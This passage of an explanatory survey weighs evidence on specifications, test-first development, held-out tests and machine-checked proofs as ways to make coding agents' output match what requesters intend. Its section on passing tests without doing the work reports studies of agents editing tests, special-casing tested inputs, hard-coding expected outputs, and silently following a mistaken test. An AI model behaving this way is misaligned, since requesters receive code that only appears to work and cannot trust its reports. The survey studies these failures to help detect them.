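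The benefit was largest for models that made the most mistakes without the general text. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44 defects to 9, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 12 to 4. Two tasks whose own wording already stressed time zones produced no defects in any model, with or without the general text. This suggests that the models needed the information but that its source mattered little. Some of the overall gain might come from extra reasoning prompted by a longer message, since Dhuri did not test a neutral text of the same length to rule that out.

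Dhuri wrote the rules, the tasks and the nine checkers, so the 84% reduction applies to defects the text was designed to prevent, in tasks likely to provoke them. Nobody tested whether the programs did what the tasks required. Transmission problems cut off 14 programs written with the text and only two written without it, which may have hidden some defects. This can't explain the result, because if the 14 had contained as many defects as the average program written without the text, the total for programs written with it would have risen from 23 to about 31.

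No person reviewed the programs in this study, so it measured how well the written requirements prevented defects, not how many defects would have gone undetected. A reviewer might have caught some of the 148 defects. But Dhuri points out that security scanners such as Bandit have no rules for money arithmetic or repeated payments, so a team relying on scanners would miss the defects that the requirements reduced most.

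The result also shows that specifications can prevent some interaction failures, contrary to the assumption in the earlier worked example. Defects involving repeated requests fell from 32 to 2, and the $80 refund came from a repeated request of this kind. The developer may not know to write the rule until the first such incident, but afterwards one sentence can protect every later task from the known form of the failure. The human time per task then becomes very small, as it does for a test that runs on many changes.

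An agent may break a rule even when the specification states it. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares two periods in a software project, one using Anthropic's Opus model and the other using GLM, a cheaper alternative. Developers wrote detailed specifications in both periods. Opus's code generally matched them after a few rounds, but GLM more often violated the specified data types and the boundaries between components, and developers had to repair the code. The tasks also differed between the periods, so the difference in results may not be due to the model alone.

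### Specification-driven development

Since 2025, several tools have adopted specification-driven development, in which the developer and agent first write a specification file and the agent then works from that file instead of from a conversation. The best known are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and OpenSpec. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, with 92% of the files first added in 2026.

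The human often writes very little of the specification. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and found that agents drafted most specifications while people supplied the intent and reviewed the draft. In the student projects studied in *Is This Code Mine?*, requests for a specification had a median length of 120 words. One request was just "you can write the spec", and another asked in 66 words for a specification for every part of an application. Only 39% of the lines of code added to these projects came from changes that referred to an existing specification.

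A specification drafted by the agent can expose a gap if the requester reads it and reacts. One of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees read drafts while asking, "is that what I want?" But most users of the tools read specifications only in part or had another agent check them. In a sample of 266 active repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single recorded author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but a long specification that nobody reads closely contains little more of the requester's knowledge than the short message the agent worked from.

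In *WiseSpec*, Tian (2026) tested how much an agent can gain from writing its own requirements without human help. The WiseSpec system searches the existing code for information related to the task and puts it into a structured list of requirements. It then generates a program and tests from that list. If any test fails, it looks for a conflict, omission or ambiguity in the requirements, revises them and tries again.

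Tian compared WiseSpec with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a collection of long tasks from real software projects, WiseSpec raised the success rate from 24% to 35% when both systems used DeepSeek-V3.2. With Claude Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 53% to 56%. As in Dhuri's study, the model that did better unaided gained less.

The gains show that some of the information that seems to be missing is already in the code, where an agent can find it without taking up anyone's time. WiseSpec cannot find what only the requester knows, and the tests it generates repeat any wrong guess in its requirements. Tian reports only success rates, so the study does not show how many of the failed attempts a developer would have accepted.

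Evidence on specification-driven development as a team practice is weaker still. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, argue that specifications can serve as a contract between people and agents, so that a reviewer checks the code against it instead of working out what somebody meant. They present this as a theory, ran no experiment, and knew of no peer-reviewed study that had measured the practice's effects on teams. They were motivated by the strain on reviewers, and cite industry data on more than 10,000 developers in which AI adoption was associated with 98% more merged pull requests, 91% more time spent reviewing them, and 9% more defects per developer.

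*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that repositories with better specifications tended to have fewer bugs per thousand lines of code. The correlation was only −0.18, so specification quality accounts for about 3% of the variation in the repositories' bug-density rankings. Even that correlation may exist because careful teams write both better specifications and better code. The bug counts also exclude undetected bugs, so the correlation is weak evidence about undetected failures.

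Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues heard from believed that specifications made agents more reliable. They could not separate any such effect from the models' rapid improvement over the same months. After using the method for months, one team wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." These opinions come from people interested enough to try the method and talk about it, and they cannot reflect failures those people never noticed.

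### Instruction files and overlong specifications

Although 267 words of standing rules helped so much, adding written guidance does not always help. Many projects keep an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of every task. According to Dhuri, the largest controlled study of these files, by researchers at ETH Zurich, found that they did not generally improve agents' task completion rate and sometimes reduced it. They also raised costs by more than 20%. This held whether developers or a model wrote the files. A second study that Dhuri cites, by Khatri, found no general benefit in 288 runs. Its agents failed because they couldn't implement the solution, and more information about the project didn't help them do so.

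Dhuri's explanation is that typical instruction files describe how a team works, including its coding style and procedures, while the 267-word text states what must be true of the result. That is plausible, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of instructions under the same conditions. The studies also measured different things. The ETH Zurich researchers counted completed tasks, and Dhuri counted particular defects without checking whether the programs worked. A rule against storing money as floating-point numbers could prevent rounding errors in every payment program and still make no difference to scores on a benchmark that rarely involves money.

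Adding rules can also make each one less effective. Dhuri cites work by Dente, Satriani and Papotti in which agents building the server side of an application followed structural constraints less reliably as more were added. Dhuri's text adds seven constraints to its list of general rules, and nobody has tested whether a version with 30 would work as well. Such limits may ease as models improve, but a team can test whether it still needs a rule by removing it and seeing whether the defects return.

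Specifications often grow because people include instructions for building the software as well as what it should do. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 specifications and estimated that 77.6% of the sample contained such detail, although the leading tools' guidance discourages it. Users included it because agents can't guess things like a company's internal error codes, and because some developers did not trust agents with complex parts of the job. This detail becomes wrong when somebody changes the code without updating the specification. In the refund task, "add a refunds table to the database" may be out of date within a week, while "refund only the unused months" will stay correct however often the code is rewritten.

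### Requirements that appear later, and the time they take

Some requirements emerge only once there is something to look at. People interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that drafting a specification clarified their intentions, but that those intentions kept developing as they built the software.

An old specification can cause failures when requirements change. Onagh and Nayebi gave all their participants an additional rule after the first submission, such as no Friday meetings starting after 15:00. Four of the 24 programs in the long-template group then failed a test they had previously passed, compared with two of 24 in each of the other groups. Detailed specifications therefore don't make changes safe, though eight cases are too few to show that they make changes riskier.

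Keeping specifications up to date takes work that many teams skip. In the repositories Agarwal and colleagues studied, 81.5% of specification files had no recorded changes after they were created. Some of these files are meant to be permanent records of a single piece of work, so an unchanged file isn't necessarily a neglected one. Either kind can still mislead an agent in the way Eisele describes. Some practitioners avoid the problem by deleting the specification once the work is finished and keeping the acceptance tests.

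The evidence is weakest on human time. Onagh and Nayebi do not report how long participants spent filling in the templates, so we can't tell whether spending the same time on testing or reading the code would have removed as many failures. Agarwal and colleagues note that an agent can help draft a specification in minutes, but their interviewees complained of extra planning and review. In a subset of repositories, the median specification was 673 words long, which takes about three minutes to read at an ordinary pace and longer to compare with what one actually wants.

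Practitioners seem to make a rough version of this calculation. Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied wrote specifications for large new features and skipped them for small changes, bug fixes and throwaway scripts. Some decided by risk instead, and wrote the most rigorous specifications where a failure would do the most harm. The two rules conflict on the refund limit, which takes only a few lines of code but determines how much money leaves the company.

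## Tests written before the code

The refund limit takes one sentence to state and a few minutes more to write as a test. Programmers have written tests before code on and off for decades, a practice called test-driven development. The programmer writes a small test, runs it to see it fail, writes just enough code to make it pass, tidies the code, and starts again with the next test.

### What a test fixes and what it leaves open

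Suppose the developer writes the refund code by hand. In the first test, a customer who paid $120 cancels after nine months and should get $30. The test fails because the code does not exist yet, which confirms that it can fail. The quickest way to make it pass is to write a function that always returns $30. That function fails the second test, in which a customer cancels after six months and should get $60, so the developer has to write the real calculation. The developer then writes the test that refunds $70 twice.

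Some of the benefit comes before anything runs, because writing a test can show the developer a gap in the specification that only they can close. To write the first test, the developer has to fill in the expected refund, which means choosing between $120 and $30, a choice the original request left open.

Each test covers only one case, though. Code that counts whole months and code that counts days would both pass the two cancellation tests, but a customer who leaves ten days into the tenth month would get $20 from the first and about $27 from the second. Tests that use a stand-in for the payment company also won't reveal the double payment of $40.

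Research on human programmers measures what happens when one person alternates between writing tests and writing code. With a coding agent, the developer can write several tests at once and leave the agent to run them and repair the code, so the research applies only partly to agents.

### Large gains in companies, none in experiments

In 2008 Nagappan and colleagues reported a comparison of three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that had adopted test-driven development with teams that hadn't. Microsoft's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* explains that they chose the Microsoft projects from under one senior manager. In the results, reproduced in Kelly's *Study on benefits of TDD*, the IBM team had 61% as many defects relative to program size as its comparison team, and the Microsoft teams had 38%, 24% and 9% as many as theirs. The teams estimated that the method added 15–35% to initial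 development time.

Each team and its comparison team built different products, so the method may not explain the whole difference. The figures also count only defects found before release, not those still in the product when it shipped.

The advantage disappears in controlled experiments, which remove many of these differences. In *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (2020), Santos, Vegas and colleagues ran 12 experiments with 411 people at eight universities and four companies. They compared test-driven development with iterative test-last development, in which programmers also work in short cycles but write each piece of code before its test. Participants had two and a half hours to write each small program, such as one that scores a game of bowling or one that steers a vehicle around obstacles on a grid. The researchers ran about 50 held-out tests on each program for these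 two tasks.

On average, programs written test-first passed 7 percentage points fewer of the held-out tests than programs written test-last. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.5 points worse to 0.3 points better, so the difference was not statistically significant. Still, test-first is unlikely to have a large average benefit for people like these participants. Results varied a lot between experiments. Test-last did significantly better in three, and test-first in none.

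Santos, Järvinen and colleagues found similar results in *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?* (2018), which covers four experiments with 33 professionals at F-Secure, a security company, and Bittium, a telecommunications company. Test-last did better at three of the four sites. The combined difference was again 7 points and not significant. Scores were low with both methods. At Bittium, programs passed an average of 15% of the held-out tests with test-last and 2% with test-first.

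The company studies and the experiments disagree partly because they compare test-driven development with different things. Santos and colleagues tabulated 36 earlier studies, and 29 of them compared it with the waterfall model, in which programmers write the whole system before they test it. A team that moves from waterfall to test-driven development starts testing first and also starts working in short cycles. The experiments changed only whether the tests came before the code. Only five of the earlier studies used iterative test-last as the comparison, and four of those gave a figure. Three found almost no difference, from 3% worse to 2.5% better, while the fourth reported a gain of 96%.

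Lack of practice could also explain the disagreement. Everyone in the 12 experiments was new to test-driven development, and the professionals used it immediately after their training. Teams in the industrial studies had often used it for months or years. They were also building large products, where old tests catch later changes that break earlier work. This matters less in a two-and-a-half-hour exercise, which has little earlier work to break. Santos and colleagues call for experiments with people who are expert in each method, which would help separate these explanations.

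If short cycles produce most of the benefit, agents can provide them by running tests after every change, which takes no human time. The person supplies the expected results.

### Letting candidate programs find the question

People often struggle to think of the cases that would reveal a misunderstanding. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder that looks for those cases automatically. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests for the same request, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly between passing and failing. The user answers yes, no or undefined (for inputs that should never occur). TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and asks again. At the end, the user receives the remaining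 programs and the approved tests.

Suppose the model writes six refund programs. Three refund the full $120, two refund the unused months, and one refunds nothing after the first month. A test that expects a $120 refund on the day of payment scores 0, because all six programs pass it. If the test instead expects $120 after nine months, it scores 1, because three programs pass and three fail. The developer says that refund is wrong, which eliminates the three full-refund programs. The developer then confirms that the customer should get $30, which leaves the two correct programs.

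The developer is asked the right question here without having noticed the gap, because the candidate programs disagree where the request is incomplete. The method fails if every candidate makes the same wrong assumption. If all six programs had paid back $120, no test would have distinguished them and the question would not have come up.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the tool with 15 people, nine of them in academia. For each of three small Python tasks, participants had to find the correct program, if there was one, among five candidates, four of which were wrong. For one task, they saw a plain list of the five. For another, they first answered yes or no to two tests, and for the third, they supplied the tests' expected outputs themselves.

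| Average per task | Plain list | Yes-or-no questions | User supplies outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

For correct judgements, only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant, and none of the differences in time were. The times include answering the questions, so the study suggests that a couple of questions beforehand can greatly improve a review without making the whole job longer.

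Participants also made mistakes about the tests. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. After such an error, TiCoder discards every correct program. Seeing a proposed answer helped in this case, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might have accepted a wrong one just as readily. In another task, however, both proposed answers were wrong, and everyone who was asked yes-or-no questions rejected them.

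The researchers chose tasks in which the tests would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs. The study therefore shows how much good questions can help, but not how often the tool finds them. They tested this separately on two benchmarks, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Within five questions, the share of tasks for which TiCoder's first choice was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average.

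The study tested GPT-3.5 on single functions, which pose little difficulty for current models. Later work also asks the user before coding, but in different ways. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) presents CURRANTE, a tool in which the user refines a set of tests and a model writes all the code. It also presents the design of an experiment to evaluate the tool. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) covers larger programs, such as games and websites, and asks about requirements instead of test results. On three benchmarks, turning the request into a requirements document improved the code, and clarifying the requirements through questions improved it further. It is still unclear how many questions are worth asking. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing a few targeted questions with having people approve every test.

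### Tests from people and tests from agents

Agents solve many more problems with human-written tests than with their own. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly proposes a repair, runs the tests and investigates each failure. With human-written tests, the system solved 94.3% of the problems it could run from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 problems reported in real Python projects. With tests it had to write itself, it solved 68.0% and cost about four times as much per problem.

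Many of the tests the system wrote were invalid. A valid test fails before the correct repair and passes after it. The system solved 93.3% of the problems for which all its tests were valid, and Han and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter who writes a test as long as it is valid. That is plausible, but an agent probably writes valid tests more often for easy problems, which would inflate the 93.3% figure.

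The 94.3% figure also overstates the value of writing tests in advance. The human-written tests given to the system were also used to grade its work. When the system wrote its own tests, it couldn't see the ones used for grading. Some of the 26-point difference may therefore come from seeing the grading tests beforehand. Developers had also already solved the benchmark's problems, so the test writers may have known the solutions, unlike a developer writing tests before the work starts.

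Telling an agent to write more tests makes little difference to how many problems it solves. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,000 runs on the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then told two models to write new tests and two others not to. The number of problems each model solved changed by between 0 and 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. When told not to write new tests, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens (the units of text a model processes) but solved 13 fewer problems. The data can't rule out a real loss of up to about six percentage points.

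One likely reason is that an agent that misreads a request will write tests that fit the misreading. Agents also used their test files mostly to inspect values, and the files contained far more statements that printed a value than statements that checked one.

Agents' tests are as good as people's by mutation score, a common technical measure of the share of small deliberate changes to the code that the tests detect. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by Claude detected 75% of the changes, tests by Cursor 65% and tests by Codex 55%, while human-written tests detected 57%. But mutation scores are calculated on the assumption that the existing code is correct. If the code pays back $120 in month nine and the test expects $120, the test scores well even if that amount is wrong.

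*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) analysed more than 200,000 files from open-source projects and found that agents' checks were about as strong as people's, but agents' tests were more likely to pass on one run and fail on the next. It concludes that agents can reproduce the structure of rigorous tests without checking the right behaviour, and recommends human supervision.

### Passing the tests without doing the work

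An agent that can see the tests may make them pass in a way the requester never wanted. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests to contradict the written task. One version changed a single expected result, and the other added a check that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to stop and explain any faulty test rather than write code to fit it. Any pass therefore meant the agent had violated the written task.

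GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real projects when the tests required one wrong result, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of small, self-contained programming problems whose tests required one wrong result. Some agents passed by editing the tests, and others by writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

These rates describe what agents do when a test is wrong, which is unusual. Three programmers inspected 800 of TDFlow's runs, which used ordinary tests that the agents were forbidden to change, and found only seven cases of this kind. But developers do make mistakes in tests. Someone who confuses used and unused months may write a test that expects a $90 refund in month nine. An agent may then write code that pays $90 and not mention that this contradicts the written rule.

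Some of ImpossibleBench's altered tasks were defective. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later used the benchmark but excluded 54 of the 348 real-project tasks altered to expect one wrong result, and 66 of the 348 altered to include contradictory checks, because the alteration had broken the test file. ImpossibleBench's original rates are therefore approximate.

With contradictory checks, GPT-5's rate on the small problems fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers replaced a loosely worded instruction with the strict one. On real projects, the same change lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the task and call for a human worked better there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Calling for a human also alerts the requester to the contradiction so they can resolve it.

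Software can also check whether the request and the tests conflict before the agent starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this by translating both into formal statements. It correctly identified the conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 runs, or 62%. A developer using it would still have to read the tests.

Correct tests can be too narrow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a simple data format to a complete operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined the same features, as the written specification required. Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the held-out ones. Claude Code's scores on the two sets differed by 43–48 percentage points. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because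 its features failed when combined.

The gap was greater for larger programs. The worst gap was 21 points when the researchers' own solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points when it had more than 25,000. For every tenfold increase in size, the 90th percentile of the gap (the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded) rose by about 27 points. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, partly because some large programs divide easily into separate parts.

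Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means raising a measured score at the expense of the real goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) objects to using the term so broadly, since a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary mistake. SpecBench's case studies support the objection, because deliberate exploits were rare. In the most striking one, an agent building a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, stored the expected outputs of the visible tests instead of writing the translation. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the automated search kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests. A requester who accepts work because it passed the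 visible tests will miss the failure whether the agent exploited the tests or made a mistake.

Recent models differ greatly in how often they pass tests without earning it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for unearned passes among solutions that had passed the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. It classed 73% of the passes by Anthropic's Fable 5 as violations, but 11% of those by Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the share was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Each figure is based on 36 to 104 passes, and the two companies' models had different sets of tasks. The differences are still large enough that a team can't assume a rate measured on one model will hold for the next.

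### What held-out tests change

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the share of altered tasks that agents passed fell almost to zero, because an agent can't fit its code to tests it has never seen. But agents solved fewer of the unaltered tasks too. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the unaltered tasks. It also stopped them from passing by editing the tests, though they could still write code that handled only the tested inputs.

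A developer can keep some of both benefits by showing the agent some tests and holding back the rest. For the refund task, the agent might see the test for month nine and the one that refunds $70 twice, but not the test for month six or another that tries to refund $50 three times. Code that follows the rules will pass all four, while code written only to pass the visible tests will probably fail the other two. A held-out test loses its value once the agent sees it, so after a failure the developer should restate the rule the code broke rather than reveal the test.

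Adding visible tests is a less reliable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. It hardly changed on several other tasks.

Held-out tests are good at detecting departures from the specification, but they do little to reveal gaps in it, because the same person usually writes the visible tests too. A developer who never thought about customers who paid a discounted price will leave them out of both sets. A mistaken held-out test also rejects correct code, and somebody then has to find out whether the code or the test is wrong.

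Writing tests in advance also takes human time. SpecBench has an average of 59 visible and 93 held-out tests per task, far more than most developers could write for a refund feature. TDFlow used tests that already existed, so its results do not show how much developer time the extra solved problems would require.

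## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

A formal specification describes what must be true of a program's inputs and results, in a notation exact enough for a machine to check. One statement covers every payment and every cancellation date, which are too many for a developer to test individually. A proof then establishes that the code meets the specification for every permitted input.

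### Specifying a function that sorts a list

Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts numbers from smallest to largest. Its specification has a precondition, which must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which must then be true of the output. Here the precondition is that the input is a finite list of numbers.

An obvious postcondition is that the output is in order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. But a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A machine would accept a proof of that, and the proof would be valid. Adding "the output contains the same items as the input" closes the hole, as long as "same" includes how often each number occurs. If the input is a and the output is r, the two conditions are

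rᵢ ≤ rᵢ₊₁ for every position i but the last, and count(x, r) = count(x, a) for every number x

Only one list meets both, so any function that provably meets them sorts correctly.

One simple way to sort is to take numbers from the input one at a time and insert each into its proper place in a new list. The proof shows that the new list is always in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far. This is true at the start, when the list is empty and no numbers have been taken. Each insertion keeps it true, because the new number goes after every smaller one and before every larger one. When the input runs out, this statement is the same as the postcondition, so the proof holds for lists of any length.

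A developer can have an automatic solver search for such a proof, or a person or an agent can write it in a proof assistant like Lean or Rocq, which checks every step. The check doesn't depend on trusting the proof's author, so nobody has to read an agent's proof line by line.

As Lahiri explains, a program can also check the same postcondition on every run. This takes less work than proving it. The billing program could compare total refunds with the payment just before it sends any money. The check would add a little running time and stop a bad refund, but it wouldn't show in advance whether the code can produce one.

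### What a proof removes and what it leaves

For the refund feature, the developer might specify that the refunds on a payment never total more than the payment. A proof that the code meets this specification rules out the two $70 refunds on a $120 payment and every other combination that exceeds the limit, so there are no such errors left for a reviewer to find.

But this statement is incomplete in the same way as "the output is in order", because a program that refuses every refund satisfies it. To exclude that program, the developer has to specify how much a customer should get, and if they type "used months" by mistake, a proof will guarantee that every customer gets the wrong amount. A proof rules out departures from what somebody stated but leaves specification gaps in place. It may also make those gaps harder to notice, since "proved correct" gives people a strong reason to stop looking.

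Whether a proof excludes an interaction failure depends on how well it models the other system. A proof about the billing program needs a model of the payment company, which is a formal description of how the company's system may respond. If the model assumes that every request is answered immediately and only once, the proof doesn't cover the late confirmation that led to an $80 refund. If the model allows late answers, the same failure counts as a departure, and nobody can complete the proof until someone fixes the code that resends requests.

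### Where verified software has failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three store copies of the same data on several computers and must keep them consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

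| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing required a server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool passed every program after the prover had crashed |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the 11 bugs came from false assumptions about the software's surroundings. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data, much as the billing program paid the same $40 twice. Another bug was in code generated from a verified source. The code ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did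 not cover memory use. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

The gap in IronFleet's specification was harder to see. The server ignored repeated requests, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include the protection. They added a comment about the omission to the source code. Fonseca's team still counts it as a bug because people who build on such a system generally expect the protection. The other specification bug was in a Chapar example program, where a check could never fail because it tested something the program had just established.

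Two of the tool bugs together let programs pass verification even when they asserted something false. IronFleet's download included incompatible libraries that crashed the prover, and the script that ran the prover stopped reading its output before the crash message, then reported success.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and found no mistakes in the verified systems' protocols, the most intricate part of each system, despite searching specifically for them. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over a year for four unverified systems, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The totals aren't comparable, because the unverified systems are large products with many users and the verified ones are prototypes. Still, proof seems to have worked where the developers applied it. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a verified component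 can break a proved property only if the code has a bug and a second bug in the specification or verifier hides it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used a tool that generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong, so the method needed no separate source of correct answers. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

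The CompCert compiler has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Testing found six wrong-code bugs in the compiler, all in the part that first processes the source code, which the proof did not cover. In one case, the compiled test program evaluated "−1 is less than or equal to x" as false, although x could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of a processor did not limit the size of a number inside an instruction. The next tool in the chain caught those two. Testing also found a handful of crashes.

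The researchers found bugs in the middle stage of every compiler they tested except CompCert. This stage rewrites programs to make them faster. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the first stage, partly in response to the researchers' reports. The early 2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which the researchers could find no wrong-code errors, and they spent about six years of processor time looking for them.

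Together the two studies suggest where checking is still worthwhile once a proof exists. The bugs in the distributed systems were in connecting parts that were typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for those parts. The tests duplicate and reorder network messages, interrupt disk writes and check whether the verifier accepts programs it should reject. They detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but the team built them after finding the bugs, so they would probably do less well on a new system.

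### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs used to be too expensive for most software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the formal verification firm Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

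The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Each fuzz test enters a library at a particular point, and the proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the compiled program exits normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude also found and fixed bugs in the process, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

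This is a strong result about a narrow property. A library that decoded every picture upside down could pass, because the proofs don't cover whether the output is right. They also don't cover functions that the 239 entry points never reach. The choice of property probably explains much of the scale. Almost everyone wants a program not to crash, so the researchers could use one kind of specification for 123 libraries without asking each library's users what they wanted. There is no ready-made property like this for how much a customer should get back after nine months.

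Google DeepMind chose to prove properties specific to one program. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that AlphaProof Code, a system of agents, verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. Their summary gives the length of the proofs as more than three million lines, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The proofs cover a small one-to-one messaging program built on Signal's library, but not the rest of the library.

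Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what AlphaProof Code should prove and the agents produced the proofs in four weeks. People had to review only about 1% of the code base. If that percentage refers to the 6.5 million lines, they still had about 65,000 lines to read.

Both projects verified compiled programs instead of source code, so their proofs hold even if the compiler has bugs like those Yang and colleagues found. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes the same kind of proof for x86, the processor family in many ordinary computers and servers. It covers a Linux program from start to finish, and Leip believes it is the first such proof published. x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's, but far more real systems run on them.

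These projects all started from existing software. Models can also write the specification, code and proof together, and the specification is the hardest of the three to score. ScienceToStartup, a website that rates research for its commercial promise, summarises a May 2026 experiment with Claude Code on CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean. Even on these small textbook problems, two reasonable ways of judging the specifications gave quite different results. Claude's specifications were "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems. On the portion of the benchmark that was itself correct, 81.3% passed the benchmark's own scoring, which compares each specification with a reference version.

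Lahiri reports earlier work on more practical code. VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, such as linked lists and hash maps. Another system, 3DGen, turned the written standards for 20 network message formats into formal descriptions, from which a verified tool generated the programs that read those messages. 3DGen worked from published standards instead of a requester's instructions, and people had already debated the details of those standards, so it had much more to formalise than an agent would have with a two-line request for refunds.

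### Testing the specification itself

A specification can be wrong by rejecting correct behaviour or by accepting incorrect behaviour. Lahiri proposes a measure for each error, and neither requires any code. A specification is sound for a set of tests if it accepts the correct output in every test. To measure completeness, a tool alters the correct outputs and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

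For example, sorting 3, 1, 3 should give 1, 3, 3. The table shows which of four possible postconditions that result and four altered versions of it satisfy.

| Postcondition | 1, 3, 3 (correct) | Empty list | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 1, 3 | Altered outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 1 of 4 |
| In order, same numbers, ignoring repeats | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | 3 of 4 |
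| In order, same numbers equally often | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 4 of 4 |
| Every number larger than the one before | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | 1 of 4 |

The last postcondition is unsound because it rejects the correct answer whenever a number is repeated. A developer who used it would usually notice the mistake quickly, since no correct sorting function could pass. A postcondition that is too weak makes the proof easier, so the proof attempt doesn't expose the mistake.

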